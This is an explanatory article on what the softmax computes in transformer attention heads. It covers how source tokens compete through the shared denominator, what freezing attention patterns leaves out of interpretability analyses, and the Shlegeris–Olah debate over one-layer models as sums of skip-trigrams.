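# What the Softmax Computes in Transformer Attention Heads

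## Attention heads, softmax and frozen attention patterns

The softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, apply it inside every attention head, where the shares set how much the head copies from each earlier piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, often record these shares on one input and then treat them as constants. This makes the head easy to analyse because the remaining steps are linear, but the analysis then omits what the softmax did, some of which is real computation.

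### From tokens to a head's output

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position, the model keeps a running vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the stream.

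A head reads from source tokens and writes at a destination token. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and described this operation with queries, keys and values. The destination token supplies a query, $q = W_Q x_{\text{dest}}$, where $x$ is the residual stream at a position and $W_Q$ is a learned matrix. Each source token $j$ supplies a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The attention score of a source token measures how well its key matches the query:

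$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key. (Some papers call the score a logit, a word that more often means the model's output number for a candidate next token.) The softmax converts the scores into attention weights $w_j$, and the head adds this vector to the residual stream of the destination token:

$$\text{output} = W_O \sum_j w_j v_j = \sum_j w_j \, W_O W_V x_j$$

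A head's output is a weighted sum of source values, which the matrix $W_O$ maps back into the residual stream. The head's weights on one input form a table called the attention pattern, with one row per destination token. In models that generate text from left to right, a destination token may read only from itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

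The softmax is sensitive to the size of the scores. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. The 2017 base model had 64 dimensions per head, so raw dot products would typically be around 8 in size, and two scores 8 apart give weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large values make the softmax's gradients almost vanish and stall learning, so they divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

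### The softmax and its basic properties

For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a temperature $T$ above zero, the softmax gives source token $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for every weight in the row. Attention heads normally use $T = 1$, since dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ has already set the scale.

Suppose a destination token has exactly three source tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The softmax exponentiates the scores to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. It then divides each by that sum to get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

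A lower temperature sharpens the weights and a higher one flattens them. At $T = 0.5$ the same three scores give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at $T = 2$ they give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Multiplying every score by a positive number has the same effect as dividing the temperature by that number (*Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction*, 2025). A trained head has no separate temperature setting, but training can sharpen its attention weights by enlarging its queries and keys.

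The weights are always positive and sum to one. An exponential is never zero, so any source token with a finite score gets some attention. Because the weights must sum to one, A, B and C would each get a third of the attention even if they all had scores of −50, which one might read as "none of these is relevant".

More generally, adding the same constant to every score does not change the weights. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves this in one line. The constant $c$ becomes a factor $e^c$ in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and the factors cancel.

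What does matter is the score gap, the difference between two scores, and it alone fixes the ratio of their weights. At $T = 1$,

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = e^{\,s_i - s_j}$$

A's score is one above B's and two above C's, so A's weight is about 2.72 times B's and 7.39 times C's. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that two lists of scores that produce the same weights can differ only by a constant. Someone who sees only the weights can therefore tell that neighbouring scores in the example are one apart, but not whether they are 2, 1 and 0 or 102, 101 and 100. The constant doesn't affect the softmax's output. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that replacing the original scores with the logarithms of the weights gives the same result at any temperature.

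One more way of looking at the function helps with what comes later. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* presents the softmax as the solution of an optimization problem. Of all the ways to divide one unit of weight, the softmax gives the division that maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i s_i + T \cdot H(w)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight spreads. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $T = 1$, putting everything on A gives 2 + 0 = 2. Equal thirds give 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The softmax weights give 1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41, which is the best anyone can do. So the softmax sits between picking the single best source token and averaging over all of them. When the gaps are large it comes close to picking, and when they are small it comes close to averaging.

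### Where a head reads and what it moves

In full, the score is $s_j = x_{\text{dest}}^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product, as do $W_O$ and $W_V$ in the output. Elhage and colleagues based their analysis on this split between the QK circuit, which sets the scores and therefore where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what a source token contributes once the head attends to it.

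Suppose the OV circuit turns A into an increase of 6 in the output logit of one particular next word, and B and C into no change in that logit. The head then raises the logit by 0.67 × 6, or about 4.0.

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues used the split to read the weights of small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. In a one-layer model, each head amounts to a large table of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "earlier token X and current token Y make next token Z more likely". The QK circuit handles the pair X and Y, and the OV circuit handles the pair X and Z. Since neither circuit involves all three tokens, the model makes characteristic mistakes. A head that uses the earlier token "keep" to promote both "in mind" and "at bay" must also promote "in bay" and "at mind". The researchers often found such errors.

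The two circuits are separate in the algebra, but training may not shape them independently. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a replacement for an attention layer that jointly learned which information to pick up and which heads would carry it. They also trained a version that had to choose the information without regard to where it would move. At most settings, this second version did about as well or substantially worse, and its components were much harder to interpret. They concluded that what information is picked up and where it moves are likely coupled, but described the work as preliminary. They considered the core remaining problem to be how attention patterns form, which concerns the QK side, where the softmax is.

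### What freezing holds constant

Each source token's term in the output formula, $w_j W_O W_V x_j$, also depends on the other source tokens, because the denominator of $w_j$ includes all of their scores. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the pattern is, strictly, a function of all the source tokens up to the destination. They then introduced a way to set this dependence aside, which they called freezing attention patterns.

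Freezing the attention patterns takes two runs of the model. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. Each $w_j$ is then a constant, so each source token has a separate additive term that depends on no other source token. In a transformer without MLPs, the output logits become a linear function of the input tokens if one also ignores layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer reads from it.

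Freezing the attention pattern gives each source token a definite contribution to the head's output, and these contributions add up to the exact output. The method also extends through many layers, because a chain of linear steps is a product of matrices. It was first used on toy models, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, freezing both the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalization steps. They called freezing a standard approach that splits the work in two, first explaining what a model does given its attention patterns and then explaining why it attends where it does. Their attribution graphs, which chart the steps behind one output, cover only the first part.

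Freezing a head's attention pattern fixes its whole table of weights, and hence the combined effect of the queries, keys, scores and shared denominator. The source vectors $x_j$ can still vary, but a change in them reaches the head's output only through the OV circuit. Since the destination token's query mattered only for the scores, the token now affects the head's output only if it is one of its own source tokens. In the frozen model, an earlier head can still influence a later head by changing the values that the later head moves, but not by changing its queries or keys, and so which tokens it attends to.

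A frozen head gives exactly the right output on the input that supplied its attention pattern, but errors begin when the input changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model they build for each prompt to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Freezing is a cruder approximation of the attention weights, because a first-order Taylor approximation would match each weight's slope as well as its value, while a frozen weight has a slope of zero.

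### The same head with one score changed

Now we replace B with a token whose key fits the query better, so that its score rises from 1 to 3. Everything else stays the same, and B still contributes nothing to the word in question. The exponentials become 7.39, 20.09 and 1, and the shared denominator rises from 11.11 to 28.47.

| Source token | Score before | Weight before | Effect on the logit before | Score after | Weight after | Effect on the logit after |
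|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | +4.0 | 2 | 0.26 | +1.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

A's contribution falls from 4.0 to 1.6, although its key, value and score are unchanged. C's weight shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio of A's weight to C's is still 7.39.

An analyst who froze the attention pattern before the swap would predict that the logit boost stays at 4.0, since B's new token adds as little to this word's logit as the old one did. The boost actually falls to 1.6. Freezing the pattern again after the swap gives the correct total, with A contributing 1.6 and B contributing 0. But an analyst who compares the two accounts would conclude that A became less important and B did nothing, even though B's higher score caused the entire drop.

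Splitting the scores into finer parts does not fully solve this. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) broke each score into contributions from pairs of interpretable features, one at the destination and one at the source. They acknowledged that this does not directly explain the attention pattern, because the pattern depends on competition between the scores at several positions. In the example, A's score is 2 in both cases, so no breakdown of that score can account for the lost weight. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) concluded that judging a signal's effect on one source token's weight requires recomputing the whole row of weights, because the softmax couples them.

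The part that freezing removes does five kinds of work. Competition is the general kind, and the swap of B is a small example of it. In blocking, a head's attention to one token keeps another from having its usual effect, through competition. In selection, the score gaps are wide enough that nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring item. In averaging, the scores are nearly equal, which lets a head measure how frequent something is in the text. Default positions take up surplus attention harmlessly, since the weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant.

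## How source tokens compete through the shared denominator

When B's score rose in the example above, A's effect on the output fell by more than half, although nothing about A had changed. Writing the head's output as a single fraction shows why.

### The output as a ratio

Let $u_j = W_O W_V x_j$ be the vector that source token $j$ would contribute if it had all the attention. Putting the softmax formula into the formula for the head's output gives

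$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}\, u_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For fixed scores and values, the numerator of this fraction is a sum with one term per source token. Each term depends only on that token's own score and value, so adding or removing a token doesn't change the other terms. Within the head, source tokens can therefore interact only through the shared denominator.

In the example, only A affects the logit, so swapping B leaves the numerator at 7.39 × 6, or 44.3. The whole drop from 4.0 to 1.6 comes from the larger denominator.

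The qualification "within the head" matters because changing B can affect A in other ways besides competition through the shared denominator. After the first layer, the residual stream at A's position may already hold information that earlier heads copied from B, so a change in B can also alter A's score and value. Inserting a word into a text also shifts the positions of later tokens, which can change their scores.

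Source tokens would compete even without the exponential. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) study a general family of attention weights, $F(s_i)/\sum_j F(s_j)$, where $F$ can be any smooth positive function. In every member of the family, the numerator depends only on the token's own score, and all tokens share the denominator. The exponential makes the ratio of two weights depend only on the gap between their scores.

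### A threshold that the rivals set

To see what A is up against, collect the exponentiated scores of all the other source tokens into one number, $R_A$. More generally, for source token $i$,

$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + R_i}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$ turns this into

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - \log R_i)}} = \sigma(s_i - \log R_i)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $z = 0$. The quantity $\log R_i$ therefore works as a threshold. A source token whose score equals its threshold gets half the attention, and one well above it gets nearly all.

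Before the swap, the other two tokens have exponentiated scores of 2.72 and 1, so A's threshold is log 3.72, or 1.31. A's score of 2 is 0.69 above that, and the logistic function gives A a weight of 0.67. After the swap, the threshold is log 21.09, or 3.05. A's score is now 1.05 below the threshold, and its weight is 0.26.

The threshold is at least the highest rival score, and with $n$ rivals it can exceed that score by at most $\log n$. A single strong rival can therefore set the threshold almost alone, but many weak rivals together can raise it just as high. One rival with a score of 5 sets the same threshold as about 148 rivals with a score of 0.

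By the same formula, if A's score rises by a small amount $\delta$, its weight rises by about $w_A(1-w_A)\delta$. If B's score rises by $\delta$ instead, A's weight falls by about $w_A w_B \delta$. Before the swap, a rise of 0.1 in B's score would lower A's weight by about 0.016.

In the threshold form, attention without competition would keep the logistic function but fix the threshold in advance. Sigmoid attention does roughly this by shifting each score by an amount that depends only on the number of tokens, then passing it separately through a logistic function. Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026), in *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, compared such variants with the softmax in models of 124 million parameters, which they trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. They measured validation loss, the error in predicting unseen text.

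| Attention weights | Loss at about 1,000 tokens | Loss at about 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.19 | 6.28 |
| Sigmoid, each score separately | 3.19 | 9.59 |
| Sigmoid, then divided by the row's sum | 3.18 | 6.18 |

At the training length, dividing by the sum made almost no difference, so these models could evidently learn to predict text without making source tokens compete inside a head. On longer texts every version got much worse, and the one without division got worse by far the most. This is limited evidence that competition helps, because division also keeps the size of the head's output steady as the text grows, as Gao and colleagues point out, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

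Because the division makes every weight in the row depend on every score, training feedback about one source token also reaches all the others. Gao and colleagues argue that this means a source token's weight can rise again after it has become low. With a hard cutoff, a token below the cutoff would get no feedback at all. The feedback shrinks with the token's weight, though, so the score of a token with almost no attention changes slowly.

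### What a new rival costs

If a source token and $n$ competing tokens all have the same score, each gets a weight of $1/(n+1)$, which is 1/2 with one competitor, 1/10 with nine and 1/100 with 99. The more competitors a token has, the larger the score gap it needs to reach a given weight. A weight of 0.9 requires a gap of 4.4 over nine equally scored competitors and 6.8 over 99. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that if the scores stay within a fixed range, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the length of the text.

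Doubling the rivals' total always raises the threshold by log 2, or about 0.69, from $\log R_i$ to $\log 2R_i$. If the text in the example held two copies each of B and C, with the same scores as the originals, A's weight would fall from 0.67 to 0.50. Raising A's score to 2.69 would bring its weight back to 0.67. The effect is the same whether the extra total comes from copies of old rivals or from one new token with the right score.

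Now suppose instead that a fourth source token, D, joins the original three with a score of 2. The denominator rises from 11.11 to 18.50 and D gets a weight of 0.40. The other three must give up that 0.40 between them, and each gives up the same fraction of what it had:

| Source token | Score | Weight without D | Weight with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
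| D | 2 | – | 0.40 |

A loses the most attention in absolute terms, but all three lose 40% of their weight, and A's weight is still 2.72 times B's. This holds for any scores. D enlarges the denominator under every old weight by the same factor, so each old weight is multiplied by $1 - w_D$. The whole output follows the same rule:

$$\text{new output} = (1 - w_D) \times \text{old output} + w_D\, u_D$$

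So D adds its own contribution to the output and scales down everything the head was already copying. If D contributes nothing to the logit in the example, the boost drops from 4.0 to 2.4. If D would raise that logit by 6, just as A does, the boost rises to 4.8 rather than doubling, because D takes 40% of the attention from the tokens that were already there.

### When the denominator barely moves

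One new score can more than double the denominator when there are three source tokens, but it may barely change it when there are hundreds. Suppose 500 source tokens have exponentiated scores that average 2, for a total of 1,000. Replacing one of them with a token whose exponentiated score is 20 raises the total by less than 2%.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used this in the first layer of GPT-2 Small (2019). If a head spreads its attention over many positions and its scores depend only weakly on which tokens are there, its denominator is a sum of many similar terms and should stay close to its expected value for that kind of text. To test this, Gibson placed the word "the" halfway through the context window in 1,000 web texts and compared the denominators of six such heads, after factoring out each head's positional preferences.

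The denominators clustered around a common value, more tightly in some heads than in others. They varied most in three heads that all favoured stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), whose density differs a lot between texts. Computer code produced outliers in two of these three heads. For these six heads, Gibson could treat the denominators from a single sample text as constants, which turned the heads' combined output into a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens. This approximation was accurate enough to find neurons that respond to broad properties of a text, such as whether its spelling is American or British.

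Fixing the denominator is less restrictive than freezing the whole attention pattern, because each source token's own exponentiated score can still change. But it works only when no single token contributes much to the total. In the three-token example, with the denominator held at 11.11, B's score of 3 would give it a weight of 1.81, even though an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

### Why one score says little

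In a one-layer model, the QK circuit gives a table of attention scores for every pair of destination token and source token. It's tempting to look for the large entries and conclude that the head attends there. But an entry gives only the score, and the threshold comes from whatever else is in the text. A score of 5 can mean almost anything:

| Other source tokens | Weight of the token with score 5 |
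|---|---|
| One with score 0 | 0.993 |
| One with score 5 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 with score 0 | 0.13 |
| One with score 10 | 0.007 |

A source token with a huge score can still get little attention, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) gives an example with scores of 760, 752 and 750. The source token with a score of 750 gets less than one ten-thousandth of the attention.

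Part of the trouble is a baseline that varies from one destination token to the next. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, points out that a long query vector gives high dot products with all keys, relevant or not. Lee removes the baseline by subtracting from each score the mean of its row. The row-centred score, which Lee calls the energy field, is

$$E_j = s_j - \bar{s} = \frac{q \cdot (k_j - \bar{k})}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

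where $\bar{s}$ is the mean score and $\bar{k}$ the mean key of the source tokens available to that destination token. The second expression follows because the dot product is linear. It shows that a row-centred score measures how much better a key fits the query than the average key in the same text does. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and the weights stay the same.

Lee also shows that the row-centred score is the logarithm of the ratio between a source token's weight and the geometric mean of all the weights in the row. A score of 1 means a weight 2.72 times the geometric mean in any row. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, Lee measured row-centred scores on 256 tokens of Dickens. Tokens' scores for themselves averaged about 1.5, while their scores for the first position averaged about 6.1, which corresponds to roughly 450 times the geometric mean. A BOS token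 that consistently scores this far above the row's mean keeps the threshold high for every other token.

Row-centred scores reflect some of the competition between source tokens that raw scores do not. When B's score rises from 1 to 3, A's raw score stays at 2 but its row-centred score falls from 1 to 0.33. Lee calls attention a zero-sum competition because each row of centred scores adds up to zero. This is weak evidence, since any list of numbers adds up to zero once its mean is subtracted.

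The mean also gives too much influence to source tokens with very low scores. Adding a source token with a score of −50 to the original three doesn't noticeably change any weight, but it lowers the row's mean from 1 to −11.75 and raises A's row-centred score from 1 to 13.75. The distance between A's score and its threshold stays at 0.69. Row-centring is good for removing a baseline before comparing rows, but whether a source token is winning depends on how its score compares with $\log R_i$.

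### The likeness to divisive normalization

Neuroscientists knew a similar calculation long before transformers. In 1992 David Heeger proposed divisive normalization to explain how neurons respond in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In his model, a neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours. Gao and colleagues write it as

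$$R_i = \frac{f(E_i)}{\sigma + \sum_j f(E_j)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the neuron's response, $E_i$ is its excitatory input (not a row-centred score), $f$ is a nonlinear function and $\sigma$ is a constant. If $f$ is the exponential and $\sigma$ is zero, the formula is the softmax. Gao and colleagues describe softmax attention as essentially a special case of this neural competition, with the denominator playing the role of the inhibitory cells that damp a neuron's neighbours. They also note that most neurons are silent at any given moment, whereas softmax weights are never exactly zero.

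Setting $\sigma$ to zero matters more than it may seem. Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, a paper that Heeger co-wrote, use the form

$$y_i = \frac{z_i^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j z_j^2}$$

where $z_i$ is the input drive to neuron $i$, with negative drives counting as zero. Take three neurons and $\sigma = 1$. If each has a drive of 10, the responses add up to 0.997. If each has a drive of 0.1, they add up to only 0.03, so a faint stimulus leaves the whole group nearly silent. An attention head always hands out a total of 1. To copy the behaviour of the neurons, it would need an extra source token with a constant score and a value of zero, whose exponentiated score would do the job of $\sigma^2$.

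The nonlinear function differs as well. Neuroscientists commonly use a power, such as the square above, and *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* gives a general version with an adjustable exponent. With a power, the ratio of two responses depends only on the ratio of the drives. Drives of 2 and 1 give responses in a ratio of 4 to 1, and so do drives of 4 and 2, so brightening the whole scene would not change the neurons' relative responses. Under the softmax, doubling scores of 2 and 1 raises the ratio of the weights from 2.72 to 7.39, so scaling up all the scores makes a head more selective.

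The brain's version also takes time. In the circuit that Pal and colleagues model, neurons amplify one another's activity through recurrent connections, and inhibitory cells reduce this amplification when the input is strong. The responses gradually settle towards the values given by the formula, whereas a head computes the fraction directly.

In divisive normalization, a neuron's neighbours can suppress it by different amounts. *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* writes the pooled activity in the denominator as a weighted sum, with a matrix that sets how strongly each neuron suppresses each other one. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a model to the responses of macaque neurons to natural images and found that the suppression depended on the orientation of the features involved. Neurons with different weighted pools have different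 denominators, so a third neuron can strongly suppress one of them while barely affecting another. The softmax uses the same unweighted sum for the whole row, so adding a source token that reduces one existing token's weight by 40% reduces every other existing token's weight by 40% too.

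## Blocking one token by attending to another

A source token can suppress a head's output by taking most of the attention and adding nothing to the output itself. If the token's attention weight is 0.9, the rule for a new source token implies that the output shrinks to a tenth of what it would be without that token.

The blocker needs a higher score than the tokens it blocks, but the gap doesn't have to be large. If one token with a score of 5 holds nearly all the attention, adding a blocker with a score of 7.2 cuts that token's contribution to a tenth, and a score of 9.6 cuts it to a hundredth. The QK circuit produces the high score, and the OV circuit maps the blocker to something close to zero, or at least to directions that don't affect the prediction.

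### One-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams

Blocking caused a dispute over the simplest transformers, which have one attention layer and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues described such a model as an ensemble of one bigram model and several skip-trigram models. The bigram part comes from the current token's embedding, which reaches the output directly as well as through the heads. If $Y$ is the current token and $Z$ a candidate for the next one, then, leaving aside position and layer normalization,

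$$\text{logit}(Z) = \text{bigram}(Y, Z) + \sum_h \sum_j w_j^h \, \text{OV}^h(X_j, Z)$$

Here $X_j$ is source token $j$, and $\text{OV}^h(X, Z)$ is what head $h$ would add to the logit of $Z$ if it gave $X$ all its attention. Each term in the double sum looks like a skip-trigram, because it involves a source token, the current token and a next token. The researchers found one with "Israel" as the source token, "K" as the current token and "nes" as the next token, as in "Knesset".

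With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers searched for the largest ones. They wrote that they now understood the model in the way one might understand a giant linear regression. In a linear regression, each input adds a fixed amount to the result whatever the other inputs are. The attention layer doesn't work like that, because $w_j$ depends on every other source token as well as on $X_j$ and $Y$.

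### A task that needs blocking

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that one-layer transformers can compute things that no set of skip-trigrams can. His counterexample is a language with only four strings:

- ACQT
- ADQF
- BCQF
- BDQT

The letters are now the tokens themselves, unrelated to A, B and C in the earlier examples. The model reads the first three tokens and must predict the fourth. The fourth token is T if the first is A or the second is D, but not both (an exclusive-or), and F otherwise.

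Shlegeris solved the task with two heads that read from Q's position. He used scores of 100,000 and −100,000 to make the attention all or nothing, but scores much closer to zero are enough. In the table below, the "output" for a token is what a head would add to T's logit minus F's logit if it gave that token all its attention.

| Source token | Head 1 score | Head 1 output | Head 2 score | Head 2 output |
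|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | +6 | 5 | −6 |
| D | 5 | −6 | 5 | +6 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the text ACQ, head 1's exponentiated scores are 1 for A, 148.4 for C and 1 for Q, so C gets a weight of 0.987 and the head writes 0.987 × 6, or +5.92. On BCQ, C's exponentiated score is still 148.4, but B's is 22,026, so C's weight is only 0.007 and the head writes +0.04. In the threshold form, B has raised C's threshold from 0.7 to 10. Head 2 does the same with A and B exchanged and the outputs reversed.

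| Text | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | +5.92 | −0.04 | +5.88 | T |
| ADQ | −5.92 | +0.04 | −5.88 | F |
| BCQ | +0.04 | −5.92 | −5.88 | F |
| BDQ | −0.04 | +5.92 | +5.88 | T |

The two logits differ by 5.88, which gives odds of about 360 to 1 for the right answer. A and B determine which head attends to the second token, but neither contributes to the output in either head.

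### Why no sum of skip-trigrams can do it

The current token is Q in all four texts, so its bigram term is a constant, $b$. In a sum of skip-trigrams, the first token adds some amount $f$ and the second some amount $g$ to T's logit minus F's logit. These amounts may depend on position, and each may be a total over any number of heads. To get all four strings right, the sum would have to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} b + f(A) + g(C) &> 0 \\ b + f(A) + g(D) &< 0 \\ b + f(B) + g(C) &< 0 \\ b + f(B) + g(D) &> 0 \end{aligned}$$

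Adding the first and last lines gives $2b + f(A) + f(B) + g(C) + g(D) > 0$. Adding the middle two shows that the same expression is less than zero. No choice of numbers can satisfy both, so no sum of skip-trigrams solves the task.

A sum can get three of the four strings right, but only by being badly wrong about the fourth. If the four strings are equally common, its average loss can't be lower than that of a coin flip, because the four margins in favour of the right answer always add up to zero, and a negative margin raises the loss more than a positive one of the same size lowers it. No earlier token is useful by itself, because T follows half the texts that contain A, and the same is true for B, C and D.

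Rules that looked at two earlier tokens at once would solve this task, but Shlegeris argued that no fixed number of tokens per rule is enough in general. Because every score enters the denominator, one can construct, for any such number, a task that a one-layer transformer can do and a sum of such rules can't. He also noted that a single head can compute functions that skip-trigrams can't, and that he used two heads only because exclusive-or is a clean example.

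### What the frozen pattern reports

Now suppose an analyst runs the model on BCQ, freezes the attention patterns and asks where the prediction F came from. The contributions to T's logit minus F's logit are:

| Source token | Weight in head 1 | Contribution | Weight in head 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.993 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| C | 0.007 | +0.04 | 0.987 | −5.92 |
| Q | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |

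By this account, head 1 writes almost nothing, and C produces the whole answer through head 2. Every number in the table is correct, but the table doesn't show that head 1 would have written +5.92 if the text had begun with A, or that the 99% of its attention that went to B kept C out.

The frozen-weight account misses B's effect on the output. Setting B's value to zero while keeping the weights frozen doesn't change the output. But preventing both heads from attending to B and recomputing the softmax gives C 0.993 of the attention in each head. Head 1 then writes +5.96 and head 2 writes −5.96, so the model has no preference between T and F.

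If we freeze the attention patterns on ACQ and then change A to B, the total stays at +5.88, which favors T, while the real model switches to F. With the patterns fixed, the two heads are a sum of skip-trigrams, so the proof shows that no single frozen pattern can get all four strings right.

### Competing skip-trigrams

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2021 framework, accepted the example but not all of the conclusion. He described the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams, in which the OV circuit gives a skip-trigram's effect and the QK circuit gives the strength with which it competes for attention. He compared this to binding affinity in molecular biology. A protein that binds more strongly to a target can block another from binding there, but proteins can still be described by their affinities. He said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't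 realised that the competition could produce this behaviour. He added that "independent" in the paper referred to the separate heads, not to the skip-trigrams within one head.

With that amendment the description is exact, because the QK and OV tables, the bigram table and the softmax formula together determine every output of the simplified model, including all four in Shlegeris's task. But the description no longer resembles linear regression, and so loses most of what made the original reading attractive. Head 1's tables contain the rules "C and then Q make T more likely" and "D and then Q make F more likely". Head 2 has the opposite rules with the same scores. Someone who lists the strongest rules will find two pairs that cancel out, and will probably leave out B's entry, which has the highest score in head 1 but no effect on any next token.

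When Olah restated the framework in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), he described both circuits in terms of features, the properties of a text that a model represents internally. A copying head, for example, turns a feature for "this token is X" into one for "say X". This description makes the table entries easier to interpret, but they still compete in the softmax.

Shlegeris and Olah also disagreed about how much one can understand from the weights without knowing what texts the model receives. For Shlegeris, understanding a parameter means knowing its role without looking at the other parameters or the data. B's score of 10 fails this test because it matters a lot if B appears in the same texts as C and D, and not at all if B never does. He gave the hypothetical example of a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. On Python code, the head might attend strongly to Python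 keywords and write nothing, which would turn off all its noun rules. Its skip-trigram table would still list the rules, but wouldn't show that they never operate in code.

Olah contrasted a "global story", a table of affinities, with an "on distribution story", a list of which proteins block which in practice. The list is shorter and shows what matters, but it may fail in unusual situations, where he cared most about whether models are safe. He recalled studying how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. Clear patterns appeared, but on the full range of text the same components also did other things, which were often their main function.

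The four-string model is small enough to test both accounts. "B blocks C in head 1" is true of every text in the language. But 148 copies of C have nearly the same total of exponentiated scores as one B, so in a text with one B and 148 Cs, head 1 would give about half its attention to C. This can be calculated exactly from the table, but not from the list. However, nothing in the table singles out B and C from all the combinations that a real vocabulary allows. The weights alone are enough to work out what the model would do with any given text, but Shlegeris is right that explaining what a particular score is for also requires knowledge of the texts.

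### Blocking in trained models

Shlegeris built his two heads by hand, although he expected that a model would easily learn them in training. His construction does not show how far real one-layer language models depart from a sum of skip-trigrams, and his evidence on that was informal. Some participants in REMIX, a research programme run by Redwood, had studied this, and he summarised their results as showing that the model was "somewhat but not excellently described as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams". He gave no figures, and said he had seen no persuasive evidence on whether the approximation is useful for interpretability.

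A clearer case comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), in which Conerly, Jermyn and Olah studied a two-head model trained on an artificial task. The task consisted of skip-trigrams that all start with the same token, 0. For example, if 0 appeared earlier, then 4 should follow 1 and 5 should follow 2. A single head can't do this by attending to 0, since its OV circuit would write the same thing whether the current token was 1 or 2.

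The model's solution uses two heads. The first always attends to the current token and predicts the completion as if 0 had appeared. When 0 is absent, the second head also attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output, so the two cancel. When 0 is present, the second head attends to 0 instead and writes nothing, which blocks the cancellation and leaves the first head's prediction in place. This description is simplified. The researchers found that trained models divide the skip-trigrams between the heads, so each head makes the prediction for some skip-trigrams and does the cancelling for others.

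Another trained model is weaker evidence than it first appears. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, likened his argument to Shlegeris's and trained one-layer models on a simplified puzzle about names. Each sequence contains two names and then repeats one of them, and the model must predict the other. (GPT-2 Small solves a version in ordinary English with a longer chain of heads, some of which suppress the repeated name.) Adhikari's model was always right with two heads, but with one head it gave each name a probability of about 50%.

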